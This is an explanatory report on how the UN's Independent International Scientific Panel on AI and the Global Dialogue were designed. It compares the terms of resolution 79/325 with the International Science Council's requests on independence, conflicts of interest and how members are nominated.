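# The International Science Council and the design of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

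## The International Science Council, the UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a United Nations body of 40 experts who report once a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments and others at which the Panel presents its report. Neither body can make rules. The Panel assesses what existing research shows, and governments discuss its findings at the Dialogue.

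The International Science Council (ISC), a non-governmental association of scientific organisations based in Paris, is not part of the UN. It has argued that the UN should draw on science more regularly, and the Panel is an attempt to do that for AI.

### The ISC and its standing at the UN

The International Science Council (ISC) has more than 250 member organisations, including international scientific unions, national academies, research councils and associations of young scientists, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It took its present form in 2018, when the International Council for Science, whose members came mostly from the natural sciences, merged with the International Social Science Council. Members' dues pay for most of its work. In 2025 it also had funding from a few outside sources, including the China Association for Science and Technology, the US National Science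 Foundation and New Zealand's business ministry. Peter Gluckman's term as president ran to October 2026, and Robbert Dijkgraaf, a theoretical physicist and former Dutch science minister, was due to succeed him.

Only member states vote in the General Assembly, so the ISC is limited to submitting papers and trying to persuade them. However, it has good access to the UN. It co-chairs the Scientific and Technological Community Major Group, through which scientific organisations take part in the UN's yearly review of the Sustainable Development Goals. It also belongs to the network around the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the UN's leadership across all disciplines and is separate from the Panel. During 2025 the ISC's leaders held about 25 meetings in New York with national missions, UN offices and partner organisations. The ISC reports that it argued at a UN forum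 on science and technology that year that scientific input should move from ad hoc consultation to structured, continuous engagement.

The two new AI bodies keep the usual division between states and everyone else. *UN AI Governance*, by the human rights and technology organisation Global Partners Digital, puts it mildly in saying that non-governmental groups can take part "to a more limited extent". For a body in the ISC's position, much therefore depends on the detailed rules, especially those on who may nominate experts and who selects them.

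### From an advisory body to a resolution

The proposal for the Panel came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 to study how countries might cooperate in governing AI. Its final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The recommended panel was to provide impartial and reliable knowledge about AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Member states included both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future.

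The Compact committed governments to creating a panel but left open who would sit on it and how they would be chosen. In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, asked two ambassadors, Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica, to lead the talks on those questions, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

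Outside organisations gave their input early. The timetable on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists three weeks in February 2025 for their written submissions, a consultation on 18 February and an information session on 2 April. All the later entries are readings of the text, consultations on it or the release of new drafts. By June, Global Partners Digital was warning in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) of "serious concerns" about whether the two bodies would live up to their promise.

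The method of choosing members changed more than almost anything else in those months. The co-facilitators started from the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, which envisaged an open nomination process overseen by a selection committee. The first full text, the "zero draft" of 19 March, divided the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20 to set the research areas, create working groups and oversee every output. The General Assembly would have elected another 40 people to an Advisory Committee, which would contribute to outputs under the experts' lead. This account of the draft comes from *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

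On 15 May the first revision replaced that structure with a single panel of 40 members and an Independent Appointment Committee to choose them. States would have nominated and elected ten of the committee's members, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten. The states would have held their election in a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary of the General Assembly that would also have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

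Both inventions had been dropped by 4 June. Under the second revision, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the Secretary-General would launch an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. The procedure now in force is essentially the same. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the draft also wrote the principles of independence and scientific credibility into the Panel's mandate, which the previous version had not done explicitly. The draft was weak on conflicts of interest (ties, such as employment or funding, that could bias an expert's judgement or reasonably appear to), because it only encouraged candidates to disclose them.

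Three weeks later, the UN General Assembly's third revision made disclosure compulsory, barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of any one nationality. It also replaced the June text's "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts with "all conflicts of interest", which later versions kept. The new wording may well cover the same conflicts, but it gives a candidate who thinks a tie harmless more room to leave it out.

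The second and third revisions of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution would have required the Secretary-General to give due consideration to nominations from member states "and other nominations", a phrase broad enough to include those from scientific academies and unions. The fourth revision, of 17 July, dropped the whole clause. It also changed the limit of two members per nationality to two per affiliation, so in principle one country could have held many seats through different institutions. The final text restored the nationality limit and kept the affiliation limit. It also restored the reference to member states' nominations, but not the one to "other nominations". The Group of 77 (2025), the UN's bloc of developing countries, told the Assembly on the day of adoption that it had pressed for "meaningful participation in nomination processes", which may explain why the reference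 to states' nominations returned. An academy can still urge a good candidate to answer the open call, but the resolution gives its endorsement no formal standing.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, later said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body has to balance governments' need for assessments attuned to political realities with scientists' need to be free from political influence if their assessments are to be credible. The successive drafts seem to be attempts to strike that balance. States gave up a committee and a plenary of their own but kept the power to nominate candidates and make the final appointments.

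The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, told the meeting that the bloc had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### The terms of resolution 79/325

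The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has twelve numbered paragraphs over four pages. Its preamble limits the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, so they do not cover autonomous weapons or other military uses of AI.

Paragraph 1 of the resolution sets up the Panel. Its task is to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research", so it reviews studies rather than conducting new ones. It must produce one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is about the first brief, which the Panel issued on 21 September 2026. The 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity, not as representatives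 of a government, employer or institution. The first term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The resolution has no rule on whether members may serve again or how they can be removed.

Members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Members may form working groups. They may also consult outside experts, but only "informally", and this is the resolution's only provision for non-member scientists to contribute to an assessment. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but the resolution does not oblige the Panel to act on them.

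Paragraph 2 requires candidates to disclose, when they are nominated, any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so while they serve. Candidates must also commit to real participation in meetings, drafting and reviewing. The paragraph does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it sets no procedure, such as standing aside from a chapter, for a member whose disclosure reveals a conflict of interest.

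Paragraph 3 sets out the appointment process. The Secretary-General publishes criteria, issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40 of them on the basis of outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective and a balance of regions and genders. The Secretary-General must also take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to member states' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. The Assembly then appoints the members. It first did so in February 2026, approving the list as a whole by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

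Paragraphs 10 and 11 provide little staff or money. The Secretary-General is to provide a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", so the resolution brought no new budget. In practice, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. For anything further, the Panel and the Dialogue depend on voluntary contributions from states, foundations and the private sector. AI companies could therefore help fund a body that assesses their products. The resolution's safeguard is that donors' contributions must be public.

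The United Nations states in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. The resolution has no clause saying either. Governments approve the wording of summaries by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, but the resolution gives them no such right over the Panel's wording. It does not mention review or approval at all, so the Panel has to settle its own practice.

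The last paragraph allows the General Assembly to decide whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The same FAQ calls the Panel a standing mechanism, but governments could reopen its terms of reference more than a year before the first members finish serving.

### "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive"

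Paragraph 1 requires the Panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase that shapes the Panel's writing more than any other in the paragraph. The report should help governments make decisions without telling them what to decide.

To take two invented examples, the Panel could write "Clear evidence of a risk from AI may arrive too late for governments to act on it", but not "Governments should therefore license advanced AI models before the evidence is clear". The first describes a difficulty that any government faces, whatever it thinks of regulation. The second recommends a policy, which involves judgements about cost, liberty and acceptable risk that research alone cannot settle. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that the Panel's Preliminary Report of July 2026 identified the problem described in the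 first example.

The Panel can describe what licensing has achieved in other industries, or what would probably follow from having none, without recommending it, though the conclusion may be obvious to readers. Its September brief reviewed safety practices from other high-risk sectors in this way. The restriction on prescription also applies only to the report, not to Panel members' own remarks. At the Geneva session of the Dialogue, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, co-chair Bengio called for "a coordinated international and democratic approach" to AI, which is clearly a prescription. Governments may not always separate the co-chair's opinions from the Panel's findings.

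### The Dialogue and its sessions

Governments take up the Panel's findings in the Dialogue, which has a much looser brief. Paragraph 4 of the resolution describes it as a platform to discuss international cooperation and share lessons, and lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI
- the technology's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
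- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN conference. It is open to all member states and to companies, universities, civil-society groups and technical bodies, though part of the plenary is a high-level segment for governments. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write a non-binding summary, the only document the resolution requires from each session.

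Guterres launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025 and opened the call for Panel members the same day. In his speech, published as *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting* (2025), he described the Panel as an "early-warning system and evidence engine" whose assessments would inform the Dialogue and put policymakers everywhere on a more equal footing. The argument has some force for small states, because a government with no AI researchers of its own gets the same report at the same time as one with hundreds.

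The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Panel, which had first met only four months earlier, presented a Preliminary Report at the session.

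In the months before the session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others ranked safety highest, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs' summary is closer to the governments' order. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity; the persistent divides in computing power, data and skills; human rights, particularly the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation. Safety had its own discussion in Geneva but is not listed as a separate area.

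New York will host the second session on 3 and 4 May 2027, next to the UN's yearly forum on science, technology and innovation, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it. The co-chairs, whom the President of the General Assembly appointed in October 2026, are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. They have a larger job than their predecessors because paragraph 8 of the resolution requires them to hold consultations and reach "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", which will go to the review of the Global Digital Compact. The consultations are among governments, but the co-chairs must take contributions from other stakeholders into account, which gives bodies such as the ISC another chance to make their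 case.

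## What the ISC has asked for

The ISC's main requests predate the Panel. It made them in a discussion paper on AI in October 2023 and in two sets of comments on the Pact for the Future over the following winter. It did not ask for a scientific panel on AI in any of these documents. No ISC statement on the Panel itself has been found, whether on the February 2025 consultation, the drafts, the final resolution, the call for candidates, the appointments, the 2026 reports or the Dialogue. One may still exist, perhaps as a written submission or an officer's speech. For now, a comparison with resolution 79/325 has to rely on the ISC's more general statements about science and government.

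### The 2023 framework for evaluating AI

In October 2023, just before the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, the ISC published *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies*. Peter Gluckman wrote it with Hema Sridhar, a former chief scientist at New Zealand's Ministry of Defence. Its intended readers include governments, trade negotiators, regulators, civil society and industry.

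The paper starts from a gap between principles and regulation in AI governance. UNESCO, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and others had published broad principles, and governments had begun to discuss regulation, but officials had little to help them turn the principles into rules. A regulator may agree that AI should respect human rights, for example, and still not know which effects of a particular system to examine. The International Science Council argued that the non-governmental scientific community "could have a particular role" in filling this gap. It considered itself well placed because it covers both the natural and social sciences and has members around the world, whereas most voices in the debate came from industry or the major technological powers.

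The ISC's contribution was a checklist of questions to ask about a new technology, grouped under five headings: wellbeing, trade and the economy, the environment, geopolitics, and the technology itself. Some concern individual users, such as whether they can opt out of a system or challenge its output. Others are broader, such as whether technology companies will gain powers that only states used to have, or whether anyone can predict sudden jumps in a model's capabilities. The environment has only one entry, on energy and resources, while the technology section has a dozen on AI models alone. The ISC did not rank the items and wanted anyone using the checklist to consider them all.

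A list like this can stop a regulator from overlooking an effect, but it takes a scientific assessment to show how likely or serious the effect is. The ISC had considered a non-governmental assessment process but decided that a framework would be more useful, partly because others could draw on it in "any formal assessment process that emerges". The paper therefore allows for a body like the Panel but doesn't ask for one.

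The ISC says that a framework like its checklist should ideally be independent of the claims of governments and industry, "given their understandable interests", and as pluralistic as possible in its perspectives. The same reasoning applies at least as well to a body that assesses evidence, such as the Panel. Companies have a reason to overstate what their products can do, and governments may have a reason to play down the risks of a technology they hope to lead in.

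It is less clear how firmly the ISC holds these views. Its website lists the document under position papers, but the text describes it as a discussion paper, and the chief executive, Salvatore Aricò, asked for reactions in the introduction. The International Political Science Association (IPSA), an ISC member, posted an invitation for AI researchers to respond by 31 December. The ISC planned to form an expert working group if the response justified it. In 2024 it released a version for policymakers and promoted it before a meeting of OECD science ministers in April, according to the International Society for Digital Earth's *Our Mission* page.

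Gluckman and Sridhar consulted more than a dozen people, including Amandeep Singh Gill, then the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and Yoshua Bengio, then on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. The paper reports general support for the checklist approach but does not name the supporters. Bengio now co-chairs the Panel and appeared in that role beside Guterres at the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). These connections make it likely that some people around the Panel knew of the ISC's ideas, but they are not evidence that the ideas shaped it.

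### The 2024 comments on the Pact for the Future

The ISC wrote two sets of comments for the governments negotiating the Pact for the Future, both about the UN's use of science in general. It completed the first, the International Science Council's *Pact for the Future* (2024) submission, on 31 December 2023 and revised it on 7 February. Five days later, its written inputs to the *Pact for the Future* (2024) proposed wording changes to the draft that the diplomats leading the talks had circulated.

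The ISC complained that governments had made too little use of science, particularly when they acted together. Its most ambitious request was for an "institutionalized science-policy interface" in the General Assembly, a permanent arrangement for bringing research into every stage of the Assembly's decisions. The ISC argued that this would give all member states equal access to the best available science and let them act on risks earlier. It also argued that states would agree more easily if they first shared an understanding of the problem and the possible solutions.

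The first submission listed several ways to do this:

- a regular platform for scientists and governments during the Assembly's high-level week, with parallel events in the regions
- advice for national delegations on how to consult researchers before they come to New York
- expert briefings during the proceedings of the Assembly and the UN Economic and Social Council
- a list of policy priorities before each session, with a call for scientific input on them
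- networks of scientific bodies that would recommend actions to governments and others
- better evaluation of the evidence that goes to the High-level Political Forum, the UN's yearly review of the Sustainable Development Goals

The ISC credited these ideas to outside experts and offered them as options, so a government could accept the principle without choosing any of them. Several came from a 2023 briefing by the researchers Espey and Casarin for the Group of Friends on Science for Action, a group of UN member states.

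AI comes up only in the chapter on peace and security. The ISC named it alongside synthetic biology as a fast-developing technology with limited oversight, large potential benefits and serious implications if misused. It wanted the Pact to stress the importance of involving scientists in identifying and assessing the risks and benefits. This is the closest either document comes to the idea of an AI panel. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI had not yet published its final report, which proposed one.

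The second set of comments called for scientists to have a "meaningful and structured presence" in global governance. Among other changes, the ISC wanted governments to encourage regular exchanges with scientists to spot emerging problems. It also objected that the draft did not separate technology, which countries could harness, from science, which could help them understand an issue and judge the solutions. The distinction matters particularly for AI, because a government can do a great deal to promote the technology without asking researchers about its effects.

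The ISC and the Global Young Academy, an association of early-career researchers, jointly asked for young scientists to take part in the UN's deliberations on science. They argued that early-career researchers are important to science and therefore to evidence-based decisions.

Some organisations close to the ISC made separate submissions on the Global Digital Compact. The Royal Society (2023), Britain's science academy and an ISC member, commented on data protection and other themes. The Canadian hub of Future Earth (2023), a research programme that the ISC co-sponsors, asked for environmental sustainability to be a central element of the Compact. These were their own positions, and the ISC's membership is too varied for either to represent the ISC as a whole.

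### Nominating experts to the UN

The ISC's practice on nominations is easier to establish than its policy. In late 2024 it issued a *Call for nominations of experts and resources* (2024) to support the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. It sought experts who could offer scientific insights and policy advice on the board's five priorities at the time: the deep-sea environment, solar radiation modification (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), the biology of ageing, decarbonisation, and AI verification. It also collected relevant publications to get an overview of the research and find opportunities for its members to work together. The deadline for both was 26 November.

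The ISC uses much the same method elsewhere. Academies and scientific unions nominate experts, and the ISC assembles a group or passes the names on. The ISC reports that its members nominated experts for its work on plastic pollution, the oceans and the Biological Weapons Convention. They also nominated nine members of a foresight panel that the ISC ran with the UN Environment Programme. By the end of 2025, the ISC had a standing roster of more than 700 experts.

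The Panel's recruitment had no such intermediary. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* sought individuals with outstanding expertise in AI and related fields. The foresight panel was a joint project, so the ISC had a say in its membership. It had no comparable claim to a say in the membership of a body that governments had created, although it could readily have offered them candidates from fields well beyond computer science.

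### The ISC's work in 2025

In 2025 the UN held its consultation on the Panel, negotiated every draft of the resolution, adopted it and called for candidates. The ISC's annual report for that year does not mention the Panel or the Dialogue, although it lists activities as small as an introductory workshop on science filmmaking. The report would probably have included a major ISC campaign on the Panel, but it might have left out a short written submission.

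The ISC's leaders also had opportunities to raise the subject in private. In New York that year, they met with the Office of the President of the General Assembly, who had chosen the two ambassadors, from Spain and Costa Rica, to lead the talks on the Panel. The report gives only general purposes for the leaders' meetings, and the countries it names do not include Spain or Costa Rica.

Most of the ISC's own work on AI that year was about how AI affects research, a natural priority for an association of scientific organisations, rather than how governments should assess AI. It warned that AI could widen the gap between well-equipped science systems and those with poor infrastructure, little access to data or weak regulation, especially in the Global South. On 8 September, 13 days after the Assembly created the Panel, the ISC published three short guides to AI in science, covering the types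 of AI, the data they need and their environmental impact.

Two passages in the report are still relevant to the Panel. In the foreword, Gluckman and Aricò warned that much of what AI generates looks like knowledge but is opinion without evidence. Guterres raised a similar concern in July 2026, when he told UN reporters that the Panel should help the world separate "science from slop". The report also describes an ISC position on research funding, in which the ISC called for clear disclosure of funding sources, conflicts of interest and governance arrangements as a condition of public trust.

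Other groups were much more specific. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil-society coalition, wanted the Panel to have strict conflict-of-interest rules, a ban on members with industry backing, and a funding model that would prevent donors from shaping its agenda, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. The ISC's general principles support similar aims, but they don't settle whether, for example, a researcher with a part-time post at an AI company should be able to serve.

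### The requests and the resolution

The table compares the ISC's requests with the terms of the UN General Assembly (2025) resolution. The ISC made all of these requests in other contexts, so "met" means only that the resolution is consistent with the request. No source shows that the ISC was responsible for any clause.

| Subject | What the ISC wanted | What resolution 79/325 provides | Result |
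|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Analysis independent of government and industry claims (2023 framework) | Members serve in a personal capacity, but states appoint them and companies may donate | Partly met |
| Independence | Disclosure of funding, conflicts of interest and governance (2025 position) | Members must disclose interests, though not to the public; donations are public | Partly met |
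| Scientific credibility | A wide range of disciplines and perspectives (2023 framework) | Selection must consider interdisciplinary perspective, region and gender | Met |
| Scientific credibility | Equal access to the best science for all states (2024 submission) | The Panel presents a yearly report at a meeting open to every member state | Met |
| Scientific credibility | Scientists' help in assessing AI's risks to peace and security (2024 submission) | The Panel's remit excludes the military domain | Partly met |
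| Scientific credibility | A permanent place for science in the General Assembly (2024 submission) | The Panel's co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year | Partly met |
| Nominations | A part for young scientists in UN deliberations (2024 submission) | The selection criteria do not mention age or career stage | Unmet |
| IPCC model | No request found | No comparison possible | None |

The first entry could arguably be "unmet", because the ISC treated both governments and companies as interested parties, and the resolution leaves both some room for influence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the Panel and more involvement in nominations, and richer countries strongly resisted this during the talks. However, the ISC's standard applied to the content of the analysis, and the ISC asked for independence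 only "ideally". A member who serves in a personal capacity has no duty to defend a government's claims, even if that government voted for the appointment.

In the ISC's argument, disclosure is meant to earn the public's trust, so the public has to be able to see what is disclosed. The resolution falls short here because it guarantees public disclosure of donations but not of members' own interests.

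The Panel cannot consider military matters, so it can meet only part of the ISC's request on peace and security. It can probably still examine how criminals or terrorists might misuse civilian AI systems, which seems close to what the ISC had in mind when it mentioned AI and synthetic biology together.

The Assembly briefings are the closest thing to the permanent arrangement that the ISC wanted. According to a UN transcript, the President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, welcomed Bengio and Maria Ressa to one of them, an informal meeting of the full Assembly. The resolution describes the briefings as an "interactive dialogue", so governments can question the scientists as well as listen to them. But the briefings cover only AI, while the ISC wanted scientific input across the Assembly's whole agenda. They also give a regular hearing only to the Panel's two co-chairs.

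Early-career researchers could apply to join the Panel like anyone else, but they may have found it harder to accept a place. The UN does not pay members for their three years of service, and junior researchers usually have less freedom to take on unpaid work. A selection criterion for career stage, like those for region and gender, would have partly met the ISC's request.

The negotiators removed a reference to "other nominations" that might have given scientific organisations a formal right to propose members. The ISC often nominates experts to other UN work, but there is no evidence that it asked for this reference or objected when it was removed.

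## Independence and the choice of members

At the Panel's first meeting in March 2026, António Guterres told members that their assessments would be independent of any government, company or institution, "including the United Nations", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. A panel could be independent of one of these but not another. For example, a professor at a state university may rely on a government for a salary while having no ties to AI companies, and a company researcher with no government ties may own shares in a firm whose products the Panel assesses.

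The UN's main safeguard is that members serve in their personal capacity. They have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The promise gives a member good grounds to refuse a minister or manager who asks for a change to the text. But it covers only instructions, and members keep their salaries, shares, research grants and job prospects, any of which can also affect their judgement.

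### Independence from governments

Governments sometimes talk about members as if they were national representatives. When the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, Brazil's delegate welcomed the appointment of the Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir because she "embodies the broader approach that Brazil has consistently advocated" (transcript in United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The delegate was complimenting Ludermir, not instructing her, but the remark suggests what the Brazilian government hopes for from her.

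Some members also have public roles at home. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. Either could find it awkward to endorse a finding that reflected badly on policies he helped shape. The members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis, by contrast, all have posts at US universities, which probably makes them harder for officials at home to influence.

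Funding could also affect the Panel's independence. When Guterres announced his list of candidates, a journalist asked how the UN would support the Panel when it was warning that its cash could run out by July. He replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. Germany, Japan and Spain have since contributed. In June, Bengio asked the Assembly to keep funding meetings like the one the Panel had held in Madrid in April. The request was reasonable, but the Panel may have to publish findings that are unwelcome to a government funding its next meeting.

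### Independence from companies and their funders

The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at US technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models, and Román Orús of Spain co-founded Multiverse Computing. The UN does not pay members, so those with full-time jobs probably depend on their employers' goodwill to find the time.

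There is a case for including people who work for AI companies on the Panel, because these companies build the most advanced AI systems and know things about them that outsiders don't. The European Union nevertheless chose a stricter rule for the scientific panel that supports its AI Act. Members of that panel may not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

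Even a ban on company employees may not be enough. Writing about the EU panel in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that AI providers had spent years investing in think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. It concluded that the European Commission could not hope to manage the resulting conflicts of interest. If that is right, such a ban would exclude the most visible ties but miss many others, such as a professor's research grant from an AI company. The argument supports publishing members' interests more strongly than it supports any particular list of banned employers.

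### Independence from the UN

The UN's own agencies have something to gain from the Panel's findings. Several work on AI and compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations, according to Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. A finding that countries need more help with AI skills, for example, could support an agency's case for a larger programme. Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, and that they did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which now coordinates it.

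UN staff had a substantial part in the Preliminary Report. Nine officials from five UN bodies served as rapporteurs, and three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. The university's staff answered to the Panel on content and to the university only on administration, which the UN describes as a protection for scientific independence. The report mentions no such arrangement for the rapporteurs.

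Ties to companies can also come through a UN agency. ITU, which helps staff the Panel's secretariat, is convening a separate AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chair is Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and its members include Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Common Dreams. The commission planned its first meeting for 8 July 2026, a week after the Panel released its Preliminary Report, so it probably had no influence on that report, but it could have more influence on later ones.

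### Four ways to choose members

How members are chosen affects all three kinds of independence, because members may feel some loyalty to whoever chose them. It also affects whether governments will listen to the panel.

| Method | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination by governments | Governments have a reason to take the findings seriously | Nominees may feel they owe their government something |
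| Nomination by scientific bodies | Researchers assess the quality of candidates' work | Some of these bodies depend on state or company money |
| Open application | Candidates need no sponsor | Reviewers have great power, and good people may not apply |
| Selection by the Secretary-General with approval by the Assembly | One office can balance disciplines, regions and genders | UN officials control the list, and governments can reject it |

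The UN combined all of these except nomination by scientific bodies.

Some proposals gave governments a say at a later stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended having experts draft the annual report and then giving an advisory council the chance to review it, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. This would have eased the pressure on the selection of experts but risked political pressure on the text.

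### The case for nomination by scientific bodies

The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of academies of science, medicine and engineering, already chooses experts in this way. It asks all its member academies to nominate candidates for its study panels, and the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* treats their nominations as essential to finding people of the highest competence. The ISC often collects nominations from its members too. Applied to the Panel, the argument would run roughly as follows:

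1. The Panel's assessments can only be as good as its members' judgement of research.
2. Researchers can recognise good judgement in their own field better than diplomats or UN officials can.
3. Academies and scientific unions can gather researchers' opinions across many countries and disciplines, and can approach strong candidates who would not apply on their own.
4. Scientific bodies have less to gain or lose from the findings than governments, AI companies or UN agencies do.
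5. The UN should therefore invite scientific bodies to nominate candidates and give weight to their choices.

The claim about researchers' judgement is convincing for technical work but less so for a panel that covers everything from machine learning to children's rights. A computer scientist is not obviously better than a UN official at choosing a specialist in child safety. Academies also tend to elect people late in their careers, so they may overlook younger candidates. The UN did not lack applicants, so scientific bodies would have been more useful for sorting them, or for persuading a few outstanding people to apply, than for finding more candidates.

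The weakest premise is that scientific bodies have less at stake. Many national academies receive public money, and some are part of the state. A government that wanted a particular person on the Panel could have its academy nominate them, which would make the nomination look more independent than it was. The ISC itself receives some government money. International scientific unions are harder for any one government to control, but their members in AI may still rely on company grants.

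The InterAcademy Partnership warns in its policy that allegations of conflict of interest or bias can undermine the reports of even a fully competent panel. It does not treat nomination by academies as a solution to this problem. Nomination by scientific bodies mostly helps with competence, so a panel still needs separate rules on interests.

Another objection is that governments may ignore a panel they had no part in choosing. Oweke makes the general point that scientists who are completely isolated from governments can produce findings that are of no use to policymakers. This would be a serious problem if scientific bodies appointed the members themselves, but it is much less serious if they only nominate candidates and the General Assembly still makes the appointments, as it does now. Giving governments a role also does not guarantee their support. The United States could nominate candidates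 and vote on the list, which included two Americans, but it still opposed the Panel.

Overall, the argument supports letting scientific bodies nominate candidates as one route among several, but not giving them control of the list.

### The selection of 2025–26

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Candidates had to fill in a form and send a résumé of no more than three pages, both in English. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each place.

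ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications. Guterres called this an "independent review", according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. It was independent in the sense that no government or company ran it, but the three organisations helped to choose experts they would later work for as staff of the Panel's secretariat.

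Guterres sent the General Assembly his list of 40 on 4 February 2026. It had 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities, with two people each from China, Germany and the United States. Both Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, came from universities.

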